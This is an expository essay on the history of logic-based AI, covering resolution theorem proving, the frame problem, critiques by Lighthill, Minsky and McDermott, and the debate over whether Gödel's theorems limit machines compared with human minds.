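The Advice Taker needed an efficient way to reason with "all" and "some", which nobody had in 1958. Most early programs for this kind of reasoning substituted names for variables, tested whether the resulting sentences contradicted each other, and repeated this with more names if they did not. Robinson, in *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965), replaced this cycle with a single rule called resolution.

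Resolution works on clauses, which are lists of basic statements joined by "or". Any of the statements may have "not" in front. "If A then B" becomes "not A or B", as in *Principia*. Variables such as x stand for anything. If one clause contains a statement and another contains its negation, resolution removes the two and joins the remaining statements with "or". For example, it derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C".

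Two statements often match only after some substitution for their variables. Unification is the procedure that finds this substitution, making the variables no more specific than the match requires. For example, it matches `at(x, home)` with `at(desk, y)` by substituting "desk" for x and "home" for y.

To prove a statement, the program adds its negation to the premises and looks for a contradiction. Here is a proof that McCarthy's desk is in the county:

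1. `at(desk, home)` is a premise.
2. `at(home, county)` is a premise.
3. `not at(x, y) or not at(y, z) or at(x, z)` is the general rule about "at", written as a clause.
4. `not at(desk, county)` is the negation of the goal.
5. `not at(desk, y) or not at(y, county)` follows from lines 3 and 4, with "desk" for x and "county" for z.
6. `not at(home, county)` follows from lines 1 and 5, with "home" for y.
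7. Lines 2 and 6 cancel completely and leave an empty clause.

An empty clause contains no statement that could be true, so lines 1 to 4 cannot all be true. If the premises are true, the negated goal must be false, so the desk is in the county.

In line 5, y has no specific value until line 1 supplies one. The older method would have had to choose values for x, y and z in advance, and McCarthy's six names (I, desk, home, car, county and airport) allow 216 combinations for line 3 alone.

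The difference becomes enormous when the language can build new names out of old ones, as "the father of x" does. One of Robinson's examples has five such constructions, of which two apply to one name, two to a pair and one to three. If there are T names at one stage, there are 1 + 2T + 2T² + T³ at the next. A single name therefore leads to 6 names, then 301, about 27 million, about 2 × 10²² and about 10⁶⁷. (Robinson estimated 10⁶⁴ for the last stage.) The older method would not find the contradiction before the last of these stages, but resolution finds it in one step.

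A step of this kind can be hard for a person to grasp. Robinson pointed out that logicians had traditionally kept each step simple enough for a human reader to see at a glance that it was correct. A computer does not need such simple steps, so he called his logic "machine-oriented."

He also proved that resolution is complete, meaning that it can find a proof of everything that follows from a given set of axioms. Gödel's incompleteness theorem concerns a different kind of completeness, in which the axioms settle every statement. Resolution will eventually prove any theorem that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, but it will never prove the Gödel sentence for those axioms.

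Robinson's guarantee sets no limit on how long the search may take, and it applies only when a proof exists. Suppose the clauses are "0 is a number" and "if x is a number, so is x + 1". They do not contradict each other, and a program that only applies the rule will derive that 1 is a number, then that 2 is, and so on forever. Robinson described a test that stops the search in this case, but Turing's result implies that no test can do so in every case.

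### Questions and plans as theorems

Resolution revived interest in McCarthy's proposal. At the Stanford Research Institute, Bertram Raphael and Cordell Green wrote programs that used resolution to answer questions. *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969) describes the latest of them, QA3, which could also make plans.

To answer the question "where is the box?", QA3 tried to prove that there is a place x where the box is. It then reported the value of x that it had used in the proof. To make a plan, it treated each action as something that turns one state of the world into another. Suppose a box is at b in the starting state, and a robot can push it from b to c and from c to d. The question "how can the box get to d?" becomes the claim that there is a state in which the box is at d. Green added a note to the negated claim to keep track of the answer:

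1. The box is not at d in state s, or s is an answer.
2. The box is not at c in state s, or the result of pushing it from c to d in s is an answer.
3. The box is not at b in state s, or the result of pushing it from b to c in s, and then from c to d, is an answer.
4. The result of pushing the box from b to c in the starting state, and then from c to d, is an answer.

Line 2 comes from resolving line 1 with the fact about pushing from c to d, line 3 from the other fact about pushing, and line 4 from the fact that the box starts at b. The last line contains the plan.

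QA3 solved a puzzle in which a monkey must push a box under some bananas and climb on it to reach them. The proof takes ten resolution steps, and the program generated only 28 clauses in finding it. QA3 also solved the three-disc Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs. In that search it generated 98 clauses and kept 25, of which 12 played no part in the proof. Green warned that the puzzle could be much harder with four discs.

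The results depended heavily on how people wrote the axioms. Several users of QA3 tried to describe the Tower of Hanoi in logic, and many of their versions led to no solution. Green also asked QA3 to write a program that sorts a list of numbers. He could find a suitable proof himself, but QA3 could not find one in a reasonable time until he restated the problem with different axioms. He hoped that a future theorem prover would choose its own strategy or change the representation. With QA3 a person had to do this, and it was arguably the hardest part of the work.

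### The frame problem

Once a plan involves several states, the program needs information about what each action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simple example. Suppose that, under the axioms, painting an object changes its colour and moving it changes its position. A red object is in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The axioms imply that the object is now in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

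McCarthy and the computer scientist Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. They had tried to prove that a person can start a conversation with someone by looking up their number and dialling it. The proof failed until they added the premise that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking something up in the telephone book.

Each such addition is called a frame axiom, and their number grows quickly. With 20 actions and 50 facts that might change, there are 20 × 50 = 1,000 action-fact pairs. If each action changes two facts, the other 960 pairs each need an axiom that the action leaves the fact unchanged. One more action would add about 50 axioms. A household robot with 1,000 actions and 10,000 facts would need about ten million.

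The axioms also lengthen the proofs. To use a fact after ten actions, the program must prove ten times that an action left the fact true. Green noted that a theorem prover would take a long time to find a plan if it had to do this for many facts. For the institute's robot, he wrote a single axiom stating that all the objects the robot was not pushing stay where they are. He added that this is sometimes false, since a pushed object may hit another one. His remedy was to have the robot look again after each push and make a new plan if necessary.

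McCarthy's airport example avoided the frame problem only because it left out time, an omission Bar-Hillel had complained about. Its premise that the car is at home has no date, so the premise still holds after the drive to the airport. The frame problem was therefore a new conceptual difficulty that appeared as soon as anyone made the example a little more realistic.

In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, who worked on the same robot, dealt with the frame problem in a planner called STRIPS. Each action came with a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete, and the program left all other facts unchanged. One instruction about how to update a database thus replaced nearly a thousand axioms. Most later programs have done something similar, which the computer scientist Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. It can go wrong when a change has side effects, as when a robot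 takes a cup from a cupboard and a spoon in the cup moves too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers including Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor took this up as a broader question about how any thinker could know which of its many beliefs an action affects. That question is close to Bar-Hillel's objection of 1958.

### Combinatorial explosion and the Lighthill report

Even without frame axioms, a theorem prover has too many possible steps. Suppose a program starts with 100 clauses and resolves every pair it can, and one pair in ten gives a new clause. There are 4,950 pairs, so the program has about 600 clauses after the first round, almost 18,000 after the second, and about 16 million after the third. Each of the ten steps in QA3's proof for the monkey puzzle uses the result of the one before, so a program that worked this way would need ten rounds to find the proof.

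Researchers found ways to slow this growth. QA3 worked backward from the goal and deleted any clause that a more general one made redundant. Such measures helped a great deal on small problems but only postponed the explosion on larger ones, because the number of clauses still grew exponentially with the length of the proof.

By the early 1970s, the people funding the research had begun to worry about its failure to get beyond small problems. James Lighthill, a Cambridge expert on fluid dynamics, reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the head of the council wanted help deciding which projects to support. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), Lighthill presented his conclusions as the view of a lay person after two months of reading and discussion.

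The *Lighthill report* divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation for practical purposes, and C was the use of computers to study the brain and the mind. B, which was supposed to connect the other two, included robots and general problem solving. Lighthill regarded B as a failure. General methods soon became too slow because of the combinatorial explosion, and programs worked only when people supplied detailed heuristics for each problem. He expected researchers to abandon B within 25 years. The council cut its support for the field after the report.

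McCarthy objected that Lighthill's categories left out the study of problem solving in its own right, whether in machines or animals. Lighthill's 25-year forecast was also wrong. He had noted that chess programs played no better than amateurs, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, a year before the forecast period ended. His technical criticism has held up better, since Deep Blue combined very fast search with extensive chess-specific knowledge.

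Many people in the field agreed with him about theorem provers. In their 1975 lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon remarked that a few runs and a look at the program are enough to show that a theorem prover has not overcome the explosion, so nobody needs to build 100 copies of it. They still believed that intelligence consists in handling symbols, but they distinguished this from formal logic, which they described as a "symbol game" with meaningless tokens. In their account, a computer's symbols can refer to things. An expression stands for an object if the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object.

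### Minsky's objections and Hayes's defence

Marvin Minsky made a more basic criticism in 1974, in an appendix to his essay "A Framework for Representing Knowledge". He argued that logic would be a poor model of thought even on an infinitely fast computer.

His first complaint was about relevance. People know facts, but they also know when a fact is worth using and when to ignore it. Axioms cannot easily express this second kind of knowledge, because an axiom can only permit further conclusions, not stop the program from drawing them.

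Exceptions cause trouble for the same reason. In the stock example, the axiom "all birds fly" lets the system prove that a penguin flies. Adding the fact that penguins do not fly produces a contradiction without removing the false theorem. One can write "all birds fly except penguins and ostriches", but there are also birds with broken wings, newly hatched birds, birds with their feet set in concrete, and so on without end. The program would also have to prove that a particular bird is none of these before concluding that it flies, whereas a person just assumes it.

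Minsky also rejected the demand for consistency. Nobody's beliefs are entirely consistent, and he thought it more important to handle conflicts sensibly and learn from mistakes. In ordinary logic, a contradiction proves everything, so two conflicting telephone numbers in a database could in theory be used to prove that the moon is made of cheese. In practice, a program like QA3, which worked backward from its goal, would probably never combine the two numbers to answer a question about the moon. It could still give two incompatible answers to a question about the telephone number.

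Minsky proposed storing knowledge in structures he called frames, which are unrelated to the frame problem despite the name. A frame describes a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party, and has slots for the details. Each slot contains a default value, which the program uses until it learns otherwise. The frame for a party may include a cake, so the program will assume there was one unless somebody mentions that there was only ice cream.

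Hayes answered in two papers, "In Defence of Logic" (1977) and "The Logic of Frames" (1979). He argued that Minsky and others had confused logic with one way of using it. Resolution is a search method, and a bad one for many purposes, but a person can write sentences in logic and reason with them by any other method. Hayes valued logic because it gives an exact account of what a sentence states about the world, which anyone who stores knowledge in a machine needs, whatever the notation. He then translated frames into logic. A frame for a house with slots for a kitchen and a front door amounts to the statement that every house has a kitchen and a front door. He concluded that ordinary logic could already express most of what frames could, with defaults as the main exception.

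Hayes was right about what frames mean. But in defending logic he gave up much of what McCarthy had promised, because he left open how a program should choose its steps, which was exactly what Minsky's complaint about relevance concerned. Defaults remained a problem for both.

### Attempts to repair logic

Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Default reasoning sometimes has to withdraw a conclusion when new information arrives. If I hear that Tweety is a bird, I conclude that it flies, and if I then hear that it is a penguin, I take this back. In 1980 several researchers published non-monotonic logics, which allow this. McCarthy's version, circumscription, assumes that there are as few exceptions as the known facts allow. Raymond Reiter's uses rules of the form "if x is a bird, and it is consistent to suppose that x flies, conclude that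 x flies". McDermott and Jon Doyle devised a third.

The consistency condition requires establishing that the supposition does not lead to a contradiction anywhere, and no machine can always do this for the full logic of "all" and "some". In general, therefore, no program can list all the conclusions of such a logic, so such a logic is not a formal system in the strict sense. Working programs use a limited test instead. For example, they may assume that a bird flies if a short search finds no proof that it does not.

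Non-monotonic logic was supposed to solve the frame problem with one default, that facts stay as they are unless something changes them. Steve Hanks and McDermott showed that this could fail on a very simple story, now known as the Yale shooting problem. A gun is loaded and a man called Fred is alive. Someone waits for a while and then fires the gun at Fred. We expect Fred to die, which is one exception to the default. But there is also only one exception if the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. A logic that minimises exceptions therefore does not rule out either outcome.

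People reject the second story because nothing in it would unload the gun. Logicians eventually found several ways to express this. Reiter's 1991 solution uses one axiom for each fact, and the axiom lists everything that can change that fact. An object is blue after an action if the action painted it blue, or if it was already blue and the action did not paint it another colour. In the example above, 50 such axioms replace 960. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the technical problem is "more-or-less solved". But someone still has to write Reiter's axioms, and they work only if their lists of causes are complete.

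### McDermott's change of mind

McDermott had worked on this programme for years before he gave it up in a 1987 essay, "A Critique of Pure Reason". In it he criticised the plan, which Hayes had promoted, to write down in logic what everybody knows about time, space or liquids before writing the programs. This plan makes sense only if the axioms alone largely determine what a reasoner should conclude, which requires most reasoning to be deduction or something close to it.

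McDermott no longer thought that logic was a general method for reasoning. A doctor who infers a disease from a rash does not deduce it, since other diseases cause rashes too. People often plan by starting with a rough idea and repairing it. Researchers had hoped to extend logic to cover such cases, but the Yale shooting problem suggested that they had to know the right answer first and then adjust the axioms to produce it. If so, the only way to find out whether a piece of knowledge is useful is to write a program that uses it.

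The journal *Computational Intelligence* printed his essay with many replies. Hayes titled his reply "A Critique of Pure Treason". The defenders of logic mainly answered that they had never claimed that all thinking is deduction. A doctor's guess about a patient is still a claim that can be stated exactly in logic, even if the doctor didn't reach it by deduction.

This answer is fair, but it defends a much smaller proposal than the Advice Taker, in which deduction was supposed to produce the behaviour. McDermott's argument against that larger proposal has held up well. The largest project to write down common sense in logic, Cyc, began in 1984 and ran for decades. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* notes that Cyc has often been harshly criticised for unimpressive results given its huge resources. Much of the field turned to probability. McCarthy and Hayes had considered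 probability in 1969 and set it aside, partly because nobody would have the necessary numbers, but later programs estimated them from data.

### Logic as a tool

Automated logic did much better in subjects where people can write down all the relevant facts. The design of a computer chip is a good example. It specifies every component and connection, so there is no open-ended list of exceptions, and a proof about the design can be as reliable as a proof in mathematics. (The finished chip may still have physical faults.)

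In 1994 a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions, and the company set aside $475 million to deal with the problem. Intel, AMD and other manufacturers have since used theorem provers to check that their processors do arithmetic correctly.

Engineers often check circuits with programs called satisfiability solvers, which work on clauses without variables such as x. An engineer who has redesigned a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers can't test every pair of inputs, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them. The engineer instead describes the old and new circuits in clauses and adds the claim that their outputs differ. The solver then either finds a way to make all the clauses true, which gives an input on which the circuits disagree, or derives a contradiction, which proves that they always agree.

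Modern solvers learn during the search. When a combination of choices fails, the solver uses resolution to derive a new clause that captures the reason and excludes every other combination that would fail in the same way. This lets solvers handle many industrial problems with millions of clauses. Combinatorial explosion remains possible, since no known method is fast on all such problems, but engineers' problems usually have enough regularity for the solver to exploit.

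Programmers also turned resolution into a way of writing software. Alain Colmerauer and his group in Marseille developed the language Prolog in 1972, with ideas from the logician Robert Kowalski. A Prolog program consists of facts and rules, and running it means asking for a proof. For speed, Prolog tries the rules in the order the programmer wrote them and gives up Robinson's guarantee of completeness. Given the two facts and the rule about "at" from the proof above, it quickly confirms that the desk is in the county. But if asked whether the desk is at the airport, it keeps applying the rule to the rule's own subgoals and never answers. A Prolog programmer therefore has to think about the order of the steps as well as the truth of the statements, much as Minsky had said.

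Theorem provers also became useful to mathematicians, though more slowly than Simon had predicted. In 1996 a program written by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, after about eight days of computing. McCune worked at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, where Robinson had developed resolution.

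## The argument that Gödel's theorem limits every computer, 1947 to the present

While programmers struggled to make computers prove elementary theorems, several logicians and philosophers argued that every computer must miss some truth of arithmetic that people can recognise. The American logician Emil Post had the idea in 1941, before those computers existed, when he wrote that once someone has made a logic machine, "we could prove a theorem it does not prove". He then doubted that this makes people more than machines, and decided it shows only that people cannot build a machine able to do all of their own thinking. Post's paper was not published until 1965, after others had published the bolder conclusion. The philosopher Stanisław Krajewski tells this history in *Humans, Machines, and Gödel* (2020), a journal issue about the argument.

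### Turing on infallible machines

Turing faced the argument as an objection to his own plans. In February 1947 he lectured in London on a computer he was designing for the National Physical Laboratory. His *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine* ends with the question of whether a machine could be intelligent. For some logical systems, no machine can tell in every case whether a formula is provable, so a machine built for this task must sometimes fail to answer. A mathematician who got stuck would look for new methods of proof and so, according to the objection, should eventually reach a decision.

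Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. It could sometimes give a wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and other people let them try again. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that the theorems put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that makes mistakes.

Allowing a machine to make mistakes is not enough to make it intelligent, since a machine that answered "yes" to every question would also escape the theorems. Once a machine may err, its intelligence depends on how good its methods are, and Gödel's theorem has no bearing on that. Turing suggested that a machine might improve its methods by changing its own instructions and by contact with people, since mathematicians also need long training.

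In a report the next year, Turing used a well-known story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, who as a schoolboy added up a long sum almost at once. In Turing's version, the sum is 15 + 18 + 21 and so on up to 54. Because the numbers rise by equal steps, Gauss could multiply how many there are, 14, by the average of the first and last, 34.5, to get 483. Now suppose the teacher sets several such sums and then one that runs 23, 34, 45 and so on up to 199, but with 112 in place of 111. A boy who relies on the shortcut that makes him quick may not notice the change and will then answer 1,887, while a slower child who adds the numbers one by one will get the correct answer, 1,888.

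Turing returned to the subject in a 1950 paper, where he called it "the mathematical objection". This time he used his own theorem about machines. Suppose a machine is built to answer any yes-or-no question. Someone can describe a second machine, related to the first in a fairly simple way, and ask the first whether the second will ever answer "yes" to anything. For a suitable description, the first machine will either answer wrongly or never answer.

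Turing's short reply was that nobody had proved that people are free of such limits. He thought the objection needed a fuller answer, because a person who finds a question that a machine can't answer correctly does feel superior to it. But he pointed out that people often answer questions wrongly themselves, and that each such victory is over only one machine. Another machine may be able to answer the question that defeated the first.

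### Nagel and Newman's closing pages

The last chapter of *Gödel's Proof* contains the version of the argument that Hofstadter later attacked. Nagel and Newman reason as follows:

1. Today's calculating machines have a "fixed set of directives" built into them.
2. These directives correspond to the fixed rules of inference of a formal system.
3. A machine therefore answers problems step by step, and its directives control each step.
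4. Gödel showed that innumerable problems in elementary number theory lie outside the scope of any fixed axiomatic method.
5. Machines of this type therefore cannot answer those problems, however ingenious their mechanisms and however fast they run. People might build a machine to solve any one problem, but no single machine can solve every problem.
6. The brain may have limits of its own, but its rules of operation appear to be far more powerful than those of "currently conceived artificial machines".
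7. So there is "no immediate prospect of replacing the human mind by robots".

In a foreword to the 2001 edition, Hofstadter took this as a claim about what computers can do in principle. The wording of the comparison with the brain counts against his reading, because people who write "currently conceived" and "no immediate prospect" expect that someone may invent a different kind of machine. Krajewski also sees these phrases as signs of caution.

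Other statements in the same chapter are not hedged. Nagel and Newman claim that machines with fixed directives cannot answer certain problems, however fast or complex the machines are. A page later, they infer from Gödel's theorem that nobody has fully formalized the powers of the human intellect and nobody ever can. If every machine with fixed directives corresponds to a formal system, it follows that no such machine will ever match the human intellect. Hofstadter was therefore right about computers as Nagel and Newman understood them. They left open only whether there could be machines without fixed directives, and whether physics and chemistry might one day explain human reason.

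Nagel and Newman argue that humans are superior to machines because mathematicians can show the Gödel sentence to be true. They first say that this holds if arithmetic is consistent, but their closing pages omit that condition. The philosopher Hilary Putnam complained in 1960 that the argument was a "misapplication of Gödel's theorem, pure and simple". Nagel and Newman replied that Putnam had "dogmatically" assumed that a machine could construct every proof of its own consistency that a person could. This reply makes sense only if people might have some ability that no machine can have, which is again a claim of principle.

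The forecast of "no immediate prospect" held for decades, but it no longer holds in mathematics. The Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, writes that current models have solved major problems and are already better at some of them than most people. This does not refute the claim that computers are limited in principle, since a machine can solve many hard problems without being able to solve all of them.

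### Lucas's argument

John Lucas, a philosopher at Merton College, Oxford, dropped the hedges. He read his paper to the Oxford Philosophical Society in October 1959 and published it in 1961. Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, argues from four premises:

- A machine is a "concrete instantiation of a formal system", and the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of that system.
- A machine that models the mind must be consistent and able to do simple arithmetic.
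- By Gödel's theorem, such a machine cannot produce the Gödel sentence of its system as true.
- A person can see that this sentence is true.

He concludes that no machine can be an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas supports the comparison with formal systems by pointing out that a machine has only finitely many built-in assumptions and kinds of operation, which someone could write down as axioms and rules of inference. He allows the machine to make random choices, provided that it chooses only among valid steps. It may pick any number to add to both sides of an equation, for example, but may not add different numbers to the two sides. (Most programs do not produce statements as true in this sense, which is a separate difficulty.)

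Adding the machine's Gödel sentence as an axiom does not remove the limit, because it produces a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Lucas points out that a machine with a rule that keeps adding Gödel sentences automatically also has its own Gödel sentence, because its system is still formal.

Lucas thought Turing's remark about defeating only one machine at a time missed the point. He was claiming that minds are different from machines, not better, since machines plainly do many things better. Anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must say which machine it is and stick to the answer. Lucas then points to a truth that this machine cannot produce. A second machine could produce it, but that does not help, just as there being a larger number after every number does not give us a largest number.

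He is right about what his opponent would have to show, and the argument would succeed if people could see the truth of every such sentence.

### How anyone knows that a system is consistent

A system's Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent and false if the system is inconsistent, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including that one. To outdo the machine by knowing that the sentence is true, a person must therefore know that the machine's system is consistent.

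Seeing whether a system's Gödel sentence is true can be extremely difficult. Take the usual axioms of arithmetic and add Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, all the axioms are true, so the enlarged system is consistent. If it is false, some even number is a counterexample, the original axioms prove this by a finite calculation, and the enlarged system contradicts itself. The Gödel sentence of the enlarged system is therefore true if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Goldbach raised the question in 1742, and it was still open when Lucas wrote. If people could simply see whether Gödel sentences are true, someone could already have settled the conjecture that way.

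Experts also make mistakes about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years on a system meant to derive arithmetic from logic, and in 1902 Russell wrote to tell him that it contained a contradiction. W. V. Quine published a system in 1940, and two years later Rosser found a contradiction in it.

Putnam put the objection in general form in 1960. Given any machine, a person can find a sentence and prove that if the machine is consistent, the sentence is true. But the machine can prove this conditional too. To prove the sentence itself, the person would have to prove that the machine is consistent, and Putnam thought this unlikely if the machine was very complicated.

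Lucas was aware of the problem. A machine that models the mind must be as consistent as the mind is, so he asked whether people are consistent. Putnam had suggested to him in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. Under the ordinary rules of logic, an inconsistent machine can produce every formula, including its Gödel sentence, so Lucas's method would find no formula that the machine cannot produce. Lucas replied that people contradict themselves by mistake and not as a policy. He said that they give up one side of a contradiction when they notice it, and that they will not accept just any statement.

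Lucas also thought that people are entitled to assert their own consistency. Gödel's second theorem rules out only a formal proof of consistency inside the system, and he saw no objection to informal arguments from outside it. He added that people must assume they are consistent for thought to be possible, and that they can in a sense decide to be consistent, by resolving to remove any contradiction they find.

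But a resolution to remove contradictions does not show that there are none. The appeal to informal arguments does not help either. If a person is a machine, the machine also produces that person's informal arguments, so they cannot come from outside it. Lucas answered that a mind that is not a machine does not have this problem, which is true but assumes what he had set out to prove.

Krajewski notes that critics of Lucas have followed two lines that seem to conflict. Gödel pointed out that people may be consistent machines without knowing it, while Putnam suggested that they may be inconsistent ones. The critics do not need to agree on whether people are consistent, because Lucas's argument fails in both cases.

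Krajewski also shows that any systematic use of Lucas's method ends in a contradiction or a vicious circle. Suppose Lucas has a mechanical procedure that gives, for every consistent machine, a sentence that the machine cannot produce. Some machine then lists everything that follows from all the sentences the procedure gives. If those sentences were consistent, this machine would be consistent too, and the procedure would have to give a sentence that it does not list. But the machine lists all of them, so they must contradict each other. Lucas can avoid this only by saying that his procedure is not mechanical, which assumes what his argument was meant to prove. A mechanical procedure can write down the Gödel sentence of a given machine, but none can tell which machines are consistent, and nobody has shown that people can always do so.

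### What Benacerraf could prove

In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), the Princeton philosopher Paul Benacerraf tries to work out, step by step, what does follow from Gödel's theorems. He begins with an ambiguity in the word "prove". A machine, which he names Maud, cannot derive its Gödel sentence from its own axioms by its own rules, and Lucas cannot derive it that way either. Lucas might give an informal argument for the sentence, but Benacerraf finds nothing in Gödel's work that prevents Maud from producing informal arguments too.

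He was also unimpressed by the contest in which an opponent proposes machines and Lucas finds their flaws, because the opponent is human and can probably think up only fairly simple machines. Lucas might win every round and still be a more complicated machine than any his opponent can describe.

Benacerraf then built the best version of the argument he could. Imagine a mathematician, Ann, who can prove only truths, whether by formal or informal means. Suppose that some machine W meets these conditions:

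- Ann can prove that W has enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorems to apply.
- Ann can prove that everything W proves is something she can prove.
- W can prove everything that Ann can prove.

Since Ann can prove only truths, and can prove this about herself, she can prove that W is consistent. W can then prove it too, because W can prove whatever Ann can. By Gödel's second theorem, W must be inconsistent, so it proves falsehoods. Ann can prove everything W proves, including these falsehoods, which contradicts the assumption that she proves only truths. Therefore no machine can meet all the conditions.

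Lucas would conclude that no machine can prove everything Ann can. But it is equally possible that W proves exactly what Ann can and that she cannot establish this. She might study W's program without recognising it as her own. As Benacerraf wrote, "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one".

If W is a sealed box and Ann can only watch its output, she may be unable to work out its program, and without the program she cannot write down its Gödel sentence. Lucas tended to overlook this when he spoke of the Gödel sentence of "any" machine.

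In an appendix, Benacerraf warned that even this modest result might rest on faulty assumptions. One was that people can prove that whatever they can prove is true. Let K be a sentence that is true if and only if Ann cannot prove K. If Ann could prove K, it would be true, so she could not prove it. Therefore she cannot prove K, which means that K is true. But Ann can follow this reasoning and thereby prove K. This contradiction arises without assuming that Ann is a machine. Benacerraf hoped that someone could repair his principles without losing the result.

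### Gödel's disjunction

In a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in December 1951, Gödel himself concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve by any means. He had in mind problems about whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers.

Suppose that a machine can prove exactly those statements of arithmetic that people could prove with unlimited time, and that people prove only truths. The machine is then consistent, so its Gödel sentence is true but the machine cannot prove it. People could never settle whether the sentence is true, because they cannot prove anything that the machine cannot, and they cannot disprove a true sentence if they prove only truths. Later work in number theory showed how to turn any such sentence into the claim that a particular equation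 has no whole-number solution.

The argument does not show which half of the disjunction is true. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines, but he did not think his theorem proved it. In 1972 he told Wang that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it by experience. But they could not prove that it was equivalent to their own intuition, or even that all its theorems about whole numbers were correct. Benacerraf had already worked out a similar position in detail.

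Sieg (2013), in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, treats the claim that the mind "infinitely surpasses any finite machine" as the best point for comparing Gödel and Turing. Both thought that mathematicians go beyond any fixed set of rules when they find new methods. Gödel thought this might put the mind beyond machines, whereas Turing thought a machine might learn to do it. Sieg responds by using computers to explore how people find proofs.

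### Penrose's arguments and their critics

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose, also at Oxford, brought the argument to a much larger public in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Lucas had used it to defend free will against the view that people are automata, whereas Penrose used it to argue for a new physics. He concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate, and he looked for them where quantum mechanics meets gravity.

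In the 1989 book he considered the reply that mathematicians might follow a procedure too complicated for them to recognize as valid. He did not find this credible, because mathematicians convince each other by breaking arguments into steps that anyone with the training can see are correct.

*Shadows of the Mind* (1994) gives a more careful argument, based on Turing's work. Suppose A is a procedure for finding out that computations never stop. All the computations that take a single number as input can be listed and numbered. Given two numbers, q and n, A stops only if computation q never stops on input n. Running A with the same number for both inputs is itself a computation on a single number, so it is on the list, say as computation k. When A is given k twice, it is therefore carrying out computation k on input k, and it stops only if that same computation never stops. Stopping would be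 a contradiction, so it never stops.

Anyone who knows that A is sound can tell that this computation goes on forever, although A never reports it. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not establish mathematical truths by following a procedure they can know to be sound.

Given some reasonable assumptions, Putnam accepted this conclusion, but not how Penrose used it. In a 1995 review he asked his readers to imagine a program as long as the New York telephone book. People could write such a program down without understanding it well enough to know whether it was sound. Penrose had discussed programs simple enough to understand fully and programs too complex for anyone to write down, but he had overlooked those in between. This example is also a reply to Penrose's point about mathematical practice, because each step in a proof may be obvious to mathematicians even if the program that leads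 their brains to find and accept such steps is not.

*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which the philosopher David Chalmers thought more interesting. Suppose Ann believes that her mathematical abilities are those of a formal system F. She knows that she is sound, so she infers that F is sound, and that it remains sound if she adds the statement that she is F. She then sees that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true. But she reached this conclusion by her own methods from the assumption that she is F, so the enlarged system should be able to prove it. Gödel's theorem rules that out. Penrose concluded that Ann cannot be F.

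Chalmers replied that the contradiction in Penrose's argument comes from Ann's certainty that she is sound. He showed that this certainty leads to a contradiction under modest assumptions, even if Ann is not a machine. If so, the contradiction gives no reason to reject the assumption that she is a machine. Benacerraf had run into the same difficulty in his appendix.

The logician Solomon Feferman corrected several errors in Penrose's treatment of consistency and soundness. Penrose could repair most of them without changing his main argument, so they matter less than Putnam's and Chalmers's objections. Penrose answered his critics in 1996 and kept his position. According to Krajewski, most mathematical logicians reject both Penrose's argument and Lucas's.

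### What people could know about their own program

Disputes about what people can know to be true are hard to settle without explicit rules for "know" and "true". Logicians have therefore added these notions to arithmetic and given axioms for them. "Knowable" here means knowable by an ideal mathematician who has unlimited time and never makes a mistake. In a typical system, whatever is knowable is true, the logical consequences of knowable statements are knowable, and if a statement is knowable, then it is knowable that it is knowable. Restrictions on the language prevent anyone from forming a sentence like Benacerraf's K.

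William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson found out what such axioms allow people to suppose about themselves:

| Supposition | Result |
|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly the knowable statements of arithmetic. | Consistent with the axioms |
| It is knowable that some machine does this. | Consistent with the axioms |
| There is a particular machine of which it is knowable that it does this. | Contradicts the axioms |

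The Harvard philosopher Peter Koellner used this approach to examine the whole debate in papers from 2016 and 2018. He found that Gödel's disjunction is provable from natural axioms for knowledge and truth, but that these axioms do not settle whether the mind is a machine. Penrose's newer argument needs a notion of truth that can apply to sentences that themselves mention truth. Koellner tested the argument in a theory with such a notion and found that it still failed.

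So Gödel's disjunction holds for an ideal mathematician who proves only truths. Benacerraf's suspicion also holds, because such a mathematician, if a machine, cannot know with mathematical certainty which machine. Nagel and Newman were right that no single machine can answer every question of arithmetic correctly. But Gödel's theorem does not imply their claim that the human intellect cannot be formalized, or Lucas's conclusion about minds and machines.

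These results have rather little bearing on actual people, who make mistakes, die, and prove only a finite number of theorems. They also do not refute Turing's 1947 position. Engineers might train a machine until it did mathematics as well as people do, even if nobody could prove that it always gave correct answers, just as people cannot prove that about each other.

### Restatements since 2025

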